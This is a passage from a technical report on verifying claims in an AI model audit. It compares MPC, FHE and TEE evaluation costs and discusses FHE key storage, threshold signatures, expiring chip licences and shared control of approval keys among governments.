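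Comparisons are harder. If the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative values, 93 means −7. When server A holds 58, the secret is 7 if server B holds 49 and −7 if server B holds 35. Server A has the same share in both cases, so even finding the sign of a number requires communication. The simplest method works through the digits one at a time and takes about 64 exchanges for a 64-bit number. Newer systems reduce this to about one exchange by having the dealer prepare a pair of single-use keys for each comparison.

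Pentyala and colleagues estimate the total time as

T ≈ computation + R × τ + S / B,

where R is the number of exchanges, τ the delay for each one, S the amount of data and B the speed of the connection. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers needs 50 exchanges. Writing one token then takes 1,600 exchanges. Two servers in the same building, with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, would spend 0.16 seconds waiting. If they were in different cities, with a delay of 20 milliseconds, they would spend 32 seconds. For a 500-token answer, the waiting adds up to 80 seconds in the first case and almost four and a half hours in the second.

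The amount of data the servers send also matters. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, one non-linear function handles 14,336 values per token in every layer. To reveal the masked inputs for this function alone, each server has to send 3.7 megabytes per token, or 470 megabytes for a 128-token question.

With a fast enough connection, computation becomes the main source of delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran small models under MPC with no network delay, and much of the overhead remained. Going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds. GPUs speed up MPC less than they speed up ordinary models, because their fastest circuits don't multiply 64-bit integers.

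### How fast MPC runs language models

Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition with a system that predicted how well drugs bind to proteins, taking less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. They treated the weights as public and designed a model with fewer non-linear steps that was less than a quarter of the size of the reference model. An auditor, however, can't treat the weights as public or redesign the model.

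*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running BERT and GPT-style language models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, the previous best system of its kind, while sending 9 to 16% less data. These gains are modest next to recent progress in FHE. The paper also assumes public weights unless stated otherwise.

Pal and colleagues also used Sigma as their MPC system when they reported a 15-fold speed-up over zkLLM for a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM needed 803 seconds for a model almost twice as large, so one pass under Sigma probably took less than a minute, if both tests used texts of similar length. This would make MPC comparable in speed to the newest FHE systems for reading a question. The estimate is a poor guide to speed on long answers, for which the delay between the servers matters more.

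The faster MPC systems also rely on both servers following the protocol and not colluding. The tester and the developer could run one server each, and their conflicting interests would give them little reason to collude. But the tester would then need its own GPUs, and the developer would have a reason to cheat. Protocols that catch cheating are slower because they need extra checks. The two sides would also have to agree on a dealer, because a dealer that helped the developer could expose the questions.

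### Running the test inside protected hardware

A TEE avoids nearly all of this arithmetic. The processor keeps data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only for the protected program, so the model can run on ordinary numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a similar protected mode since the H100.

Before sending any questions, the tester has to check the manufacturer's signature and the code's fingerprint in the attestation report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a third check, that the report contains a random number the tester has just chosen. This check stops the developer from sending an old report.

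The code's fingerprint covers only what the TEE held when it started. If the program loads the weights afterwards, it has to hash them and compare the result with the evaluators' commitment. The developer should make the same checks before it releases the weights to the TEE. Both sides also need to inspect the program, because a TEE will run code that writes the weights into its answers or copies the questions to a log.

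Bicakci designed the system for a public agency that scores grant applications with a secret model. For each application, the TEE signs a record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. In the example audit, a similar record for each question would show the regulator which weights produced the answer.

Most of the extra work happens when data moves between the processor and the GPU. The machine's owner could tap the connection between the two chips, so the processor encrypts everything it sends and the GPU decrypts it. Calculations inside the GPU then run much as usual. The overhead therefore depends on how much data crosses the connection for each unit of computation.

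In claim (c), very little data crosses the connection to the GPU. The model's 62 gigabytes of weights fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so they only need to be loaded once. A current connection carries about 63 gigabytes a second, and even if encryption cut that to a tenth, loading would take only ten seconds. After that, each 500-token question is about two kilobytes. Writing all 1,000 answers of 500 tokens one after another would take around three hours at the speed of the GPU's memory and cost about $6. Each small transfer also has a fixed delay, which matters more for small models and short answers. This estimate is based on hardware speeds, not a benchmark, but the overhead would have to be thousands of times larger than estimated before FHE could compete on written answers.

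Training on several GPUs is much more vulnerable to slow data transfer, because the GPUs have to combine their gradients after every step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradients take up about 14 gigabytes. Sending them once takes 0.03 seconds over the links between H100s, which carry 450 gigabytes a second, but would take 2.2 seconds through the CPU at a tenth of the ordinary connection's speed. In the reproducibility tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an entire training step for a model of this size took about half a second on eight H100s.

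An overhead measured for answering questions on one GPU therefore cannot be used to estimate the overhead of training on many. The overhead of training depends on whether the links between the GPUs encrypt data themselves, which varies between generations of chips. A regulator should ask for a measurement on the model, number of GPUs and kind of work in question, rather than a single percentage for "confidential computing".

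### Choosing a route for claim (c)

| Route | Estimated cost of 1,000 questions | What stays hidden | Whom the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, multiple-choice | About $200; four days on one H100 | Questions and answers, from the developer; weights, from the tester, apart from what the scores reveal | The developer, to use the right weights, unless the tester mixes in questions with known scores |
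| FHE, written answers of 500 tokens | About $104,000; 52 hours on 1,000 GPUs | The same, but the tester sees many more scores unless the server chooses the tokens | The same |
| MPC | Depends mainly on the connection; no reliable figure for a model of this size | Questions and weights, from each server, but not the length of the questions | Both servers not to collude; the dealer; the developer, to supply the right weights |
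| TEE on one GPU | About $6 for written answers, plus a small overhead | Questions, from the developer; weights, from the tester | The chips' manufacturers; whoever can touch the machine; those who inspected the program |

For most tests of this kind, a TEE is the only practical choice today. Dangerous abilities usually show up in long answers, such as a working plan or a piece of code, and FHE is too slow to generate more than a handful of them. Because of the physical attacks Allen and colleagues warn about, the machine should be in a building that neither the developer nor the tester controls. A leaked attestation key would also undermine the test.

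FHE makes sense for a smaller set of multiple-choice questions that the tester would not trust any hardware to protect. Questions about making biological weapons are an obvious case, because a leak could do harm well beyond the audit. The computation would cost a few hundred dollars, so it is no longer the main obstacle. The developer would first have to convert the model and show that the approximation still works on unusual questions, which nobody in the work described here has done for a model with 31 billion parameters.

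MPC could suit a regulator that already has a data centre close to the developer's and a third organisation to act as dealer. A regulator without these would have to set them up before it could run a test.

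## Creating and storing the keys

The example audit needs at least eight keys or sets of keys, and no single organisation can safely hold them all. Most are short enough for ordinary key-storage hardware, but FHE keys can fill many gigabytes, and NIST's guidance on managing keys has no category for them. One workaround is to store a 32-byte seed and regenerate the secret key from it whenever the tester needs to decrypt something.

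FHE uses more keys than ordinary encryption. The tester encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a secret key, but the developer's servers also need evaluation keys, which let them multiply, rearrange and refresh encrypted numbers.

| Key | Who creates it | Who holds it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-signing key | The developer | The developer | Publish a commitment to different weights, or a false compute figure, in the developer's name |
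| Evaluators' signing key | The evaluators | The evaluators | Sign a report on a model they never tested, or a commitment to the wrong weights |
| Attestation keys | The chip's manufacturer, or the chip itself | Each chip | Pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE and read the questions and weights sent to it |
| Weight-encryption key | The developer | The developer, and a TEE once it has passed attestation | Decrypt a copied file of weights |
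| FHE secret key | The tester | The tester | Read every question and answer encrypted under it |
| FHE public and evaluation keys | The tester | The developer's servers | Create or alter encrypted data, but not read it |
| Log-signing key | The developer | The server that records questions and answers | Replace a day's log with a forged one |
| Certificate-signing key | A certificate authority | The authority | Vouch for an impostor's key, and so imitate any of the signers above |

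Theft of the evaluators' key would undermine claim (a), because a developer with that key could sign a commitment to a cheaper model, and all its proofs would verify. Theft of the FHE secret key would permanently expose the test questions, though it would not mislead the regulator. Replacing the key would not help, because the thief could still decrypt any old messages that someone had recorded.

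The developer can sign a false log with its own signing keys, which is a bigger worry than someone stealing them. If the keys are poorly stored, a dishonest developer could also blame a false statement on a thief.

Zero-knowledge proofs add a secret to this list only if the proof system has a one-time setup.

### From creation to destruction

NIST's main guidance on managing keys is Special Publication (SP) 800-57. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) is a draft of a new version of its first part. The draft's advice is easiest to follow with one key, such as the evaluators' signing key.

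The evaluators generate a key pair from unpredictable random numbers and keep the private key to themselves. Before the key's start date, they may use it only to prove that they have it, for example when they apply for a certificate. The certificate authority checks their identity and signs a certificate for the public key, which the developer and the regulator can then use to check signatures.

Barker and Barker generally advise against backing up a private signing key, because a second copy would create doubt about who signed. If the evaluators lose the key, they can create another and get a new certificate. An FHE secret key does need a backup, since losing it would make all the encrypted answers unreadable.

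The evaluators should replace their key after one to three years at most. This suggested limit is based more on the risk that someone gets hold of the key than on the risk that someone breaks the mathematics. After the switch, the evaluators destroy the old private key, which may mean overwriting it several times because ordinary deletion can leave traces. The regulator keeps the old public key for as long as it may need to check old reports. If someone steals the private key before the planned replacement, the evaluators have to revoke it at once.

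The guidance also recommends using each key for only one purpose. If the evaluators used the same key to sign reports and to decrypt files, they would have to destroy it to prevent forgeries but also keep it to read their old files.

### What an HSM does

A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that stores and uses private keys without releasing them in readable form. To sign a report, the evaluators' software sends the HSM the report's 32-byte fingerprint and gets back a signature. Sensors monitor for tampering and for unusual voltages or temperatures, and the device wipes its keys if they detect an attack.

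The US standard FIPS 140-3 defines four levels of protection. Software on an ordinary computer can meet the first. At the fourth, an attempt to break into the device's casing from any direction is very likely to trigger an immediate wipe of the keys.

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key hard to copy, but it does not check whether the reports it signs are true. An intruder who controls the evaluators' server can use the HSM to sign false reports until someone notices. The evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting who may request a signature, recording every use of the key and requiring several people to approve important signatures.

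HSMs work well for signatures and ordinary encryption because they have to process very little data. To sign the example model's 62 gigabytes of weights, the developer sends the HSM only their fingerprint. To encrypt the weights, the developer can use fast software with a 32-byte key and use the HSM to encrypt only that key, a method called envelope encryption. Cloud key services, many of which run on HSMs, accordingly limit each request to a small amount of data. AWS's *API Encrypt* page gives a maximum of 4,096 bytes per request for the standard type of key.

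### Why FHE keys are so large

CKKS, the form of FHE that most encrypted language models use, packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted row. The server can add or multiply two rows position by position, but it cannot pick out a single number. To combine numbers in different positions, it has to shift the whole row. For example, shifting (1, 2, 3, 4) by one place gives (2, 3, 4, 1).

After a shift, the tester's secret key can't decrypt the row until the server converts the row with a rotation key, a type of evaluation key that the tester makes from the secret key. Ünay, Franke and Woodruff (2026) explain in *KeyMemRT Compiler and Runtime* that every shift distance needs its own rotation key.

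The settings that You and colleagues used to test refreshing give an idea of the size. Each key consists of four pairs of polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, and the computer stores each coefficient as 59 remainders of four bytes:

4 × 2 × 65,536 × 59 × 4 bytes ≈ 124 megabytes.

In tests by Ünay and colleagues, rotation keys took up between 20% and 94% of the memory that FHE programs used.

Language models need many shifts because they multiply by large matrices. The simplest method for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide shifts the row by every distance from 1 to 4,095, and each distance needs its own key. At 124 megabytes each, the keys would take up about 500 gigabytes. Programmers reduce the number of keys by combining shifts. With keys for distances 1 to 63 and for multiples of 64, the server can shift by 200 places by shifting 192 and then 8. This method needs 126 keys, or about 16 gigabytes,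 and covers any distance in at most two shifts. With keys only for powers of two, 12 keys (1.5 gigabytes) are enough, but a shift of 4,095 places then takes 12 steps.

The server does not have to keep every key in working memory. Ünay et al.'s system loads each key from disk shortly before use and clears it afterwards. It used 1.74 times less memory than a system that keeps all the keys loaded, and ran 1.2 times as fast. You et al. likewise choose which keys to leave on the GPU and which to load from main memory. With either method, the tester still has to create and send the keys, and the developer still has to store them.

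Some shortcuts depend on the type of model. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) needs only four rotation keys for each convolution layer, the part of an image model that combines neighbouring pixels. Its method shifts images one pixel left, right, up or down, and combines these shifts to reach diagonal neighbours. The matrix products in a language model combine numbers from across the whole row, so four short shifts would not be enough.

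Another shortcut is to send intermediate results back to the data's owner for fresh encryption. This saves memory, but the owner's secret key must be available throughout the computation. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), an encrypted computation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU while loading its evaluation keys and other data. A version that used this shortcut needed only about 10 gigabytes and ran for almost two hours. Using this shortcut for claim (c) would also let the tester see intermediate values computed from the developer's secret weights.

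### Where the guidance falls short

Bitar, Boland and Drucker (2025) argue in *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI* that researchers have concentrated on making fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) faster and more accurate and have left key management to whoever builds the system. They describe problems they met while designing an FHE service at IBM. Evaluation keys can run to several gigabytes, and most hardware security modules can't accept keys that large or the amount of encrypted data the modules would have to decrypt.

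They also looked for FHE in NIST's SP 800-57, which they wrongly call "FIPS 800-57". It is one of NIST's recommendations, not a Federal Information Processing Standard. Under this guidance, users should choose approved algorithms, which fall into three classes: hashing, encryption with one shared key, and methods with a public and a private key. NIST has not approved any FHE algorithm, and an evaluation key fits none of the key types in the guidance.

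The missing category leaves it unclear how carefully to guard an evaluation key. The key cannot decrypt anything, but it often contains an encrypted form of the secret key, and a future mathematical attack might extract the secret key from it. Bitar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting who can obtain evaluation keys and keeping them confidential in transit. They also want a standard way to check that a key's settings are secure, and ask whether ordinary certificates can hold such large keys. A certificate could instead contain the key's fingerprint, which is always short.

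Key lifetimes are another gap. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a theft, but with FHE each new key requires encrypting the data again. This would be manageable in claim (c), where the tester would re-encrypt 1,000 short questions and send new evaluation keys. Sending 16 gigabytes of keys would take about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Changing keys would be much harder if the regulator ran the test on its own computers with encrypted weights. At the settings used by You and colleagues, each encrypted number takes up to 752 bytes instead of two. The example model would grow from 62 gigabytes to as much as 23 terabytes, and the developer would have to encrypt and send it again at every key change. The guidance does not settle how often keys should change. The weights stay on the server for a long time, while the questions need protection only briefly but may be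 more sensitive.

This arrangement also makes it hard to decide who should hold the secret key. A regulator with the key could decrypt the weights, and a developer with it could read the answers. Bitar and colleagues suggest giving the key to a TEE that decrypts only results, but they acknowledge that it is hard to verify that the regulator submits only results and not pieces of the encrypted model.

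Finally, an expiry date does not stop people from using an FHE public key in effect. A toy version of the encryption, without the small random error, shows why. Suppose the secret key is 7. To encrypt 5, the tester picks a random number, say 12, and produces the pair

(5 + 12 × 7, 12) = (89, 12).

To decrypt the pair, the tester computes 89 − 12 × 7 = 5. Someone without any key can subtract the pair from itself to get (0, 0), which decrypts to 0. Adding 42 to the first number then gives (42, 0), a valid encryption of 42 made without using the public key.

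Anyone can see the 42, so this trick cannot replace the public key for keeping data secret. But subtracting two separate encryptions of the same number would hide it. For example, the pair (26, 3) also decrypts to 5, and subtracting it from (89, 12) gives (63, 9), a less obvious encryption of zero.

Bitar and colleagues conclude that an expiry date is useful only if users have no old encrypted data or can be trusted not to misuse it. In claim (c), the developer has all the tester's encrypted questions, so the tester has to stop decrypting and destroy the secret key to end the test.

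### Storing a seed instead of the key

To work with existing HSMs, Bitar and colleagues propose storing a 256-bit seed, a random number from which a program they call a gateway can regenerate all the FHE keys. In the example audit, the tester would run the gateway.

1. The gateway generates the seed and sends it over an encrypted connection to a standard key service.
2. The key service encrypts the seed with a key tied to the tester's account and returns the result.
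3. The gateway uses the seed to generate the secret, public and evaluation keys. The same seed always produces the same keys.
4. It puts the encrypted seed, the public key and the evaluation keys into storage, which can belong to a company the tester does not trust. It then wipes the seed and the secret key from its memory.
5. When encrypted answers arrive, the key service checks the tester's credentials and decrypts the seed. The gateway regenerates the secret key, decrypts the answers and wipes the seed and the key again.

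In a variant, the key service never receives the seed. It gives the gateway a new key and an encrypted copy of that key, and the gateway uses the new key to encrypt the seed. The service can still decrypt the copy, so it could recover the seed if it also obtained the encrypted seed from storage.

Bitar and colleagues timed the method on two small neural networks, one for detecting credit-card fraud and one for heart disease. The secret keys took up 0.92 and 0.25 megabytes, so even the smaller was about 60 times AWS's limit. The stored seed took up 91 bytes, and decrypting it took four or five milliseconds. Creating all the keys for the fraud model took 0.52 seconds, longer than the 0.44 seconds for the prediction itself, so it makes sense to store the evaluation keys rather than regenerate them for every question.

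These tests used a software key service, HashiCorp Vault, although the paper also describes a version built on IBM's HSMs. The timings are also a poor guide to language models, which need far larger keys.

The method solves the size problem, because the HSM only has to protect the short key that encrypts the seed. It also leaves less time for anyone to steal the secret key from memory. In a multiple-choice test, the tester could wait and decrypt all 1,000 answers together, so the secret key would exist only briefly at the start and the end. Written answers would be riskier. If the tester had to choose each token, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would require 500,000 decryptions, and the key would probably stay in memory for the whole run.

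The secret key also becomes easier to destroy. Once the tester deletes the HSM's key, nobody can decrypt the stored seed, as long as no other copy of the seed or the secret key exists.

The tester still has to trust the gateway, which holds the secret key in readable form whenever it creates keys or decrypts answers. Bitar and colleagues recommend running the gateway inside a TEE. Unlike a TEE that runs the model, the gateway can easily be in the tester's own building, where the developer cannot touch it. Using a TEE here therefore need not defeat the purpose of FHE, which suits questions that the tester would not trust any hardware to protect.

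The tester also relies on the key service and has to protect its own login credentials, since anyone who steals the credentials could ask the service to decrypt the seed. The storage company cannot read the seed, but it could replace the tester's public key with its own and then read any questions the tester encrypted with it. The gateway should keep the public key's fingerprint and check the key against it before each use. The tester also has to keep the same version of the key-generation program, because a different version might produce different keys from the same seed.

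### Revised guidance and newer hardware

NIST published the draft by Barker and Barker in December 2025, three months after the IBM paper, and took comments until February 2026. The draft adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and a section on storage devices, including HSMs. It still lists only three classes of algorithm, and its more than two dozen key types do not include evaluation keys.

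The draft covers seeds in more detail because some of the new quantum-resistant algorithms also generate keys from them. It allows users to back up a seed to regenerate keys if they protect it. The seed method therefore fits the draft's approach to storage, even though NIST has not approved FHE itself. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, the 2020 version is still in force. Draft international standards for FHE do not cover key storage either.

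It is unclear whether hardware can handle FHE keys yet. Bitar and colleagues did not expect an HSM for FHE before a standard exists, because designing one takes years and a later standard could make it obsolete. AWS still gave a limit of four kilobytes in April 2026. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes an HSM built into every new Azure server. This keeps keys close to the programs that use them, but it helps with FHE only if the HSM also accepts much larger keys.

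The regulator can require HSMs for the audit's signing keys now, under existing guidance. If it chooses FHE for claim (c), it will have to write some of its own rules, including who may hold the evaluation keys, how long they stay valid and what the tester must do if one leaks.

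## Sharing control of keys among companies and governments

A hardware security module protects a key from theft, but it does not stop the organisation that owns the key from misusing it. In the example audit, whoever controls the evaluators' signing key can certify a model that nobody tested, or refuse to certify a competitor's. A government can order a company on its territory to do either. A key that signed the licences AI chips needed to run would give its holder even more power. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme write in *Resourced Authority* (2026) that whoever holds such a key "is the governance authority".

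The usual remedy is threshold control, in which a key works only when a set number of its holders agree. An audit could already use it to sign evidence. Some researchers also want several governments to jointly control chip licences and approve large training runs, but that would require hardware that nobody has built yet.

### Splitting a key

The simplest way to split a key is into random numbers that add up to it, as many MPC systems do, but then losing one share destroys the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more forgiving method in 1979. This small example lets any three of five holders recover a key, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

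1. A dealer takes the key, 20, picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and writes the formula 20 + 7x + 3x².
2. The dealer works out the formula at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gives each holder one of the results (30, 46, 68, 96 and 33), and deletes the formula.
3. Any three results are enough to reconstruct the formula. For the first three holders, the key is 3 × 30 − 3 × 46 + 68 = 20.

Two holders learn nothing about the key. If their shares are 30 and 46, the third share could be any of 97 numbers, and each would give a different key.

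To use the key, however, someone has to reassemble it, and the computer that does so could keep a copy. Secret sharing therefore suits keys that people rarely need, such as the backup of an FHE secret key.

### Signing without assembling the key

With a threshold signature, the holders sign jointly and the key never exists in one place. The method is easiest to follow with Schnorr signatures, a common type. A single signer picks a fresh random number and publishes a disguised form of it, from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. The signer hashes this together with the document to get a challenge, then computes the random number plus the challenge times the key. Three holders can do the same calculation in pieces:

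1. Each holder picks a fresh random number, say 11, 40 and 25, and publishes its disguised form. Anyone can combine these into the disguised form of the total, 76.
2. The holders hash the combined form with the document. Suppose the challenge is 5.
3. Each holder multiplies its share by 5 and by its multiplier from the recovery formula above (3, −3 or 1), then adds its random number. Modulo 97, the results are 73, 29 and 74.
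4. The results add up to 176, or 79 modulo 97. A single signer with the key 20 and the random number 76 would have got the same answer, since 76 + 5 × 20 = 176.

The random numbers hide the shares, so nobody can work out a share from a holder's result. Real protocols add safeguards against a holder that picks its number after seeing the others'.

The dealer still knows the whole key at the start. To avoid this, each holder can act as dealer for a random number of its own, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. The key is then the sum of five numbers that nobody puts together. Generating a key this way is easy to get wrong. Researchers reported in a notice from IACR (2024), the main academic association for cryptography, that one of the only published methods for generating an election key this way was insecure.

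Each holder could instead sign with its own ordinary key, and the verifier could count the valid signatures. This approach, often called multisignature, works with existing HSMs and shows who signed, which matters if someone is later held responsible for a false report. But every verifier needs an up-to-date list of the holders' public keys.

A threshold signature needs only one public key. When a holder leaves, the others can create new shares of the same private key without telling the verifiers. However, former holders could still sign if enough of them kept their old shares.

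Separate signatures are better for audit evidence, because a regulator can easily update its list of public keys. A single public key is more practical for chips with the key built into their circuits. NIST has a project on threshold schemes, but an audit can collect separate signatures without waiting for that project to finish.

### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose a key has five holders. Each is available 95% of the time and has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief, a corrupt employee or a government controls its share. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that at least k of them are in a given state is

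P(k or more) = Σ C(5, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(5 − i), summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of five, and p is 0.95 for availability or 0.05 for compromise. If four must agree, for example, the key works with probability 0.95^5 + 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05, or about 97.7%.

| Holders who must agree | How often the key works | Chance that enough holders are compromised to misuse it | Holders who can block it by refusing |
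|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 3 in 10 million | 1 |
| Four | 97.7% | 3 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Three | 99.9% | 1 in 900 | 3 |
| Any one | Almost always | 23% | 5 |

A single holder would be available 95% of the time and compromised 5% of the time, so requiring three of five holders to sign makes the key both more available and less likely to be misused. But with five holders, the number needed to sign and the number needed to block a signature always add up to six, so requiring more holders to sign makes the key harder to misuse but easier to block.

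If every keyholder must take part in decryption, one lost key can make the data unreadable. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost a private key, so nobody could compute the outcome. IACR had to rerun the election, this time requiring only two of the three trustees for decryption.

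The figures in the table depend heavily on the holders' shares being compromised independently. Suppose all five holders keep their shares in the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that exposes all five shares. The chance of misuse is then at least 1% under every rule, which is about 32,000 times the table's figure for the rule that requires all five holders.

If three of the five holders are allies that always follow the same government, a three-of-five rule gives that government sole control, and the chance of misuse returns to 5%, as with a single holder. Under a four-of-five rule, the bloc needs one of the other two holders, and the chance is about 1 in 200, instead of 3 in 100,000 if all five were independent. Adding more allies would help little. A regulator would gain more from holders with different suppliers, different legal systems and opposing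 interests.

### Licences that keep chips running

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, and can simply block a signal to switch off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each in control of some essential operation:

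1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with its private key. This signature is the licence.
3. The block checks the licence against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

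The owner cannot reuse an old licence because each licence works with only one random number. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks this leaves little room for protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Ansari also describes a milder design from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

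A thief with the licensing key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop working for good. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to agree before the key is used, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys don't limit the damage if the same holders store them all in the same way.

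According to Petrie and colleagues, a licence could require a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running whatever the others want, so the arrangement protects against foreign shutdowns but doesn't restrain any government. If all must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

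Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips. Longer licences also help when holders are briefly unavailable. With the availability assumed above, a rule that requires all five holders would fail on 23% of days. If each day were independent, it would fail seven days in a row only about 3 times in 100,000. But a longer licence only delays the effect of a lost share or a deliberate refusal.

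The number of signatures is also a problem. Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and each block needs two licences a day, which makes 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not consider each one, so each government would need software to sign according to an agreed policy, and whoever controlled that software would control the government's vote.

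Petrie's design also uses ECDSA signatures, which are harder to share than Schnorr signatures because the holders have to multiply secret numbers. The holders could reduce the work by putting many requests into a Merkle tree and signing only the final hash, but each block would then need extra circuits to check its place in the tree.

The hardware is the weakest part of the plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. It notes that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware protections, and that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. In April 2026, Ansari found that neither Petrie's design nor the one by Petrie and colleagues had been manufactured or tested against physical attacks. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the new chips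 would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years.

### Joint approval of training runs

Under joint approval, chips would run a particular training job only after several parties had signed it, whereas a basic licence lets a chip run without specifying what it computes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving regulators, independent auditors or an international body a share in the "start switch" for the riskiest runs. It compares this to permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar rule for a group of countries that control the supply of advanced chips.

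Sastry and colleagues call sharing control of keys among companies and governments speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. Ansari gives it the lowest of four feasibility ratings and wrote in April 2026 that no prototype existed.

The signing would be simple. The developer would write a precise description of the run, much like the one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for proofs of training, and the holders would sign its fingerprint. Making the chips reject any other job would be harder, because thousands of chips share a large run and each handles only a small part of it. Petrie and colleagues would put every chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small computer that monitors everything going in and out. These processors would exchange signed records to keep track of the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI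 Development* (2025) estimates that this would take several years to develop, or perhaps only two if the processor sits beside the chip rather than inside it.

Ansari lists four open questions about joint approval: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, who selects the signatories, and how much delay the procedure would add.

If silence counts as refusal, any signatory whose approval is required can veto a run by not responding. If silence counts as consent, an attacker could get a run approved by cutting off a signatory's connection. Requiring approval from only four of five signatories removes the need to decide how to count silence when one signatory doesn't respond, but not when two don't.

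The training run in the example audit would take about 12 days on 16,384 chips. If the chips stood idle for one day while the developer waited for signatures, the delay would cost about $790,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or 8% of the cost of the run. The developer could avoid most of this by applying early, as long as the approval also covered restarts after a hardware failure.

Sastry and colleagues also raise the problem of how much to tell the signatories. They need to know enough about the run to judge its risks, but the details may be trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with some questions, such as whether the planned computation stays below a limit. A proof can't show whether the run is a good idea, and each signatory would still have to decide what evidence it wanted. Sastry and colleagues also warn that vetoes meant to stop one reckless actor can block useful work, and that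 they give each holder great power.

### The sovereignty objection

Many governments would object to chips that another country can switch off. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering. A few states produce nearly all advanced chips, with the United States dominant among them, and importing countries would depend on the goodwill of those states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of such controls often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

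Sharing the licensing key would prevent any one country from acting alone, but only if the holders are truly independent. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states able to make chips could leave an agreement by producing chips without locks. States that import chips could not do this, so even a fair voting rule would bind them more tightly than chipmaking states.

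Petrie and colleagues offer several ways to limit the licensing power itself. When a licence expires, chips could follow baseline rules that act as a "bill of rights" for their owners. For example, the rules could always allow small clusters and approved models with approved safeguards to run. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute between governments, though a country could still lose the ability to train its own large models. The baseline rules would also have to be right from the start, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

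Governments could also prove to one another how they had used their licensing power. A government can easily prove that a licence exists by producing it, but proving that it has not secretly issued one is harder.

The least intrusive option is to use the hardware only for verification. The chips would produce signed evidence of what they had computed but would never block a computation. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives states no coercive power they didn't already have. Other countries could discover a violation but would have to respond through diplomacy, sanctions or other ordinary means.

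*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) appeals to self-interest instead. It argues that chipmakers would rather follow one international standard than make a different product for each set of national rules, and that governments which already restrict exports would get a more precise tool than an embargo. These are reasons for producers to join, but an importing country that can already buy chips without locks gains little from the change. An importing country under an embargo might accept locked chips as better than none.

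*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers pursue licences alongside the more ambitious enclosures and not wait for them. Neither is necessary for the example audit, because the regulator only wants evidence and nobody has to be able to stop the developer's chips.

### Who keeps the list of approved fingerprints

Attestation raises a similar problem of control, even without an off-switch. The verifier compares the fingerprint in an attestation report with a list of approved fingerprints, known as reference values. Anyone who can add to the list can make an unapproved model or program pass the check without stealing a key or breaking into a chip.

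Bicakci addresses this in a design for a public agency that scores grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the fingerprints of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software. It then publishes the manifest in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but reveals any attempt to change or remove an earlier entry. The agency can't later pretend it approved a different model, and the fingerprints don't reveal the scoring rules to applicants.

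The log does not stop the agency from approving something unsuitable. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency keeps the manifest that others use to check its work, and would rather have a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations keep it. Bicakci does not say how they would manage it.

In the example audit, no single party should keep the list. A workable rule is that everyone whom a bad entry could harm has to sign it:

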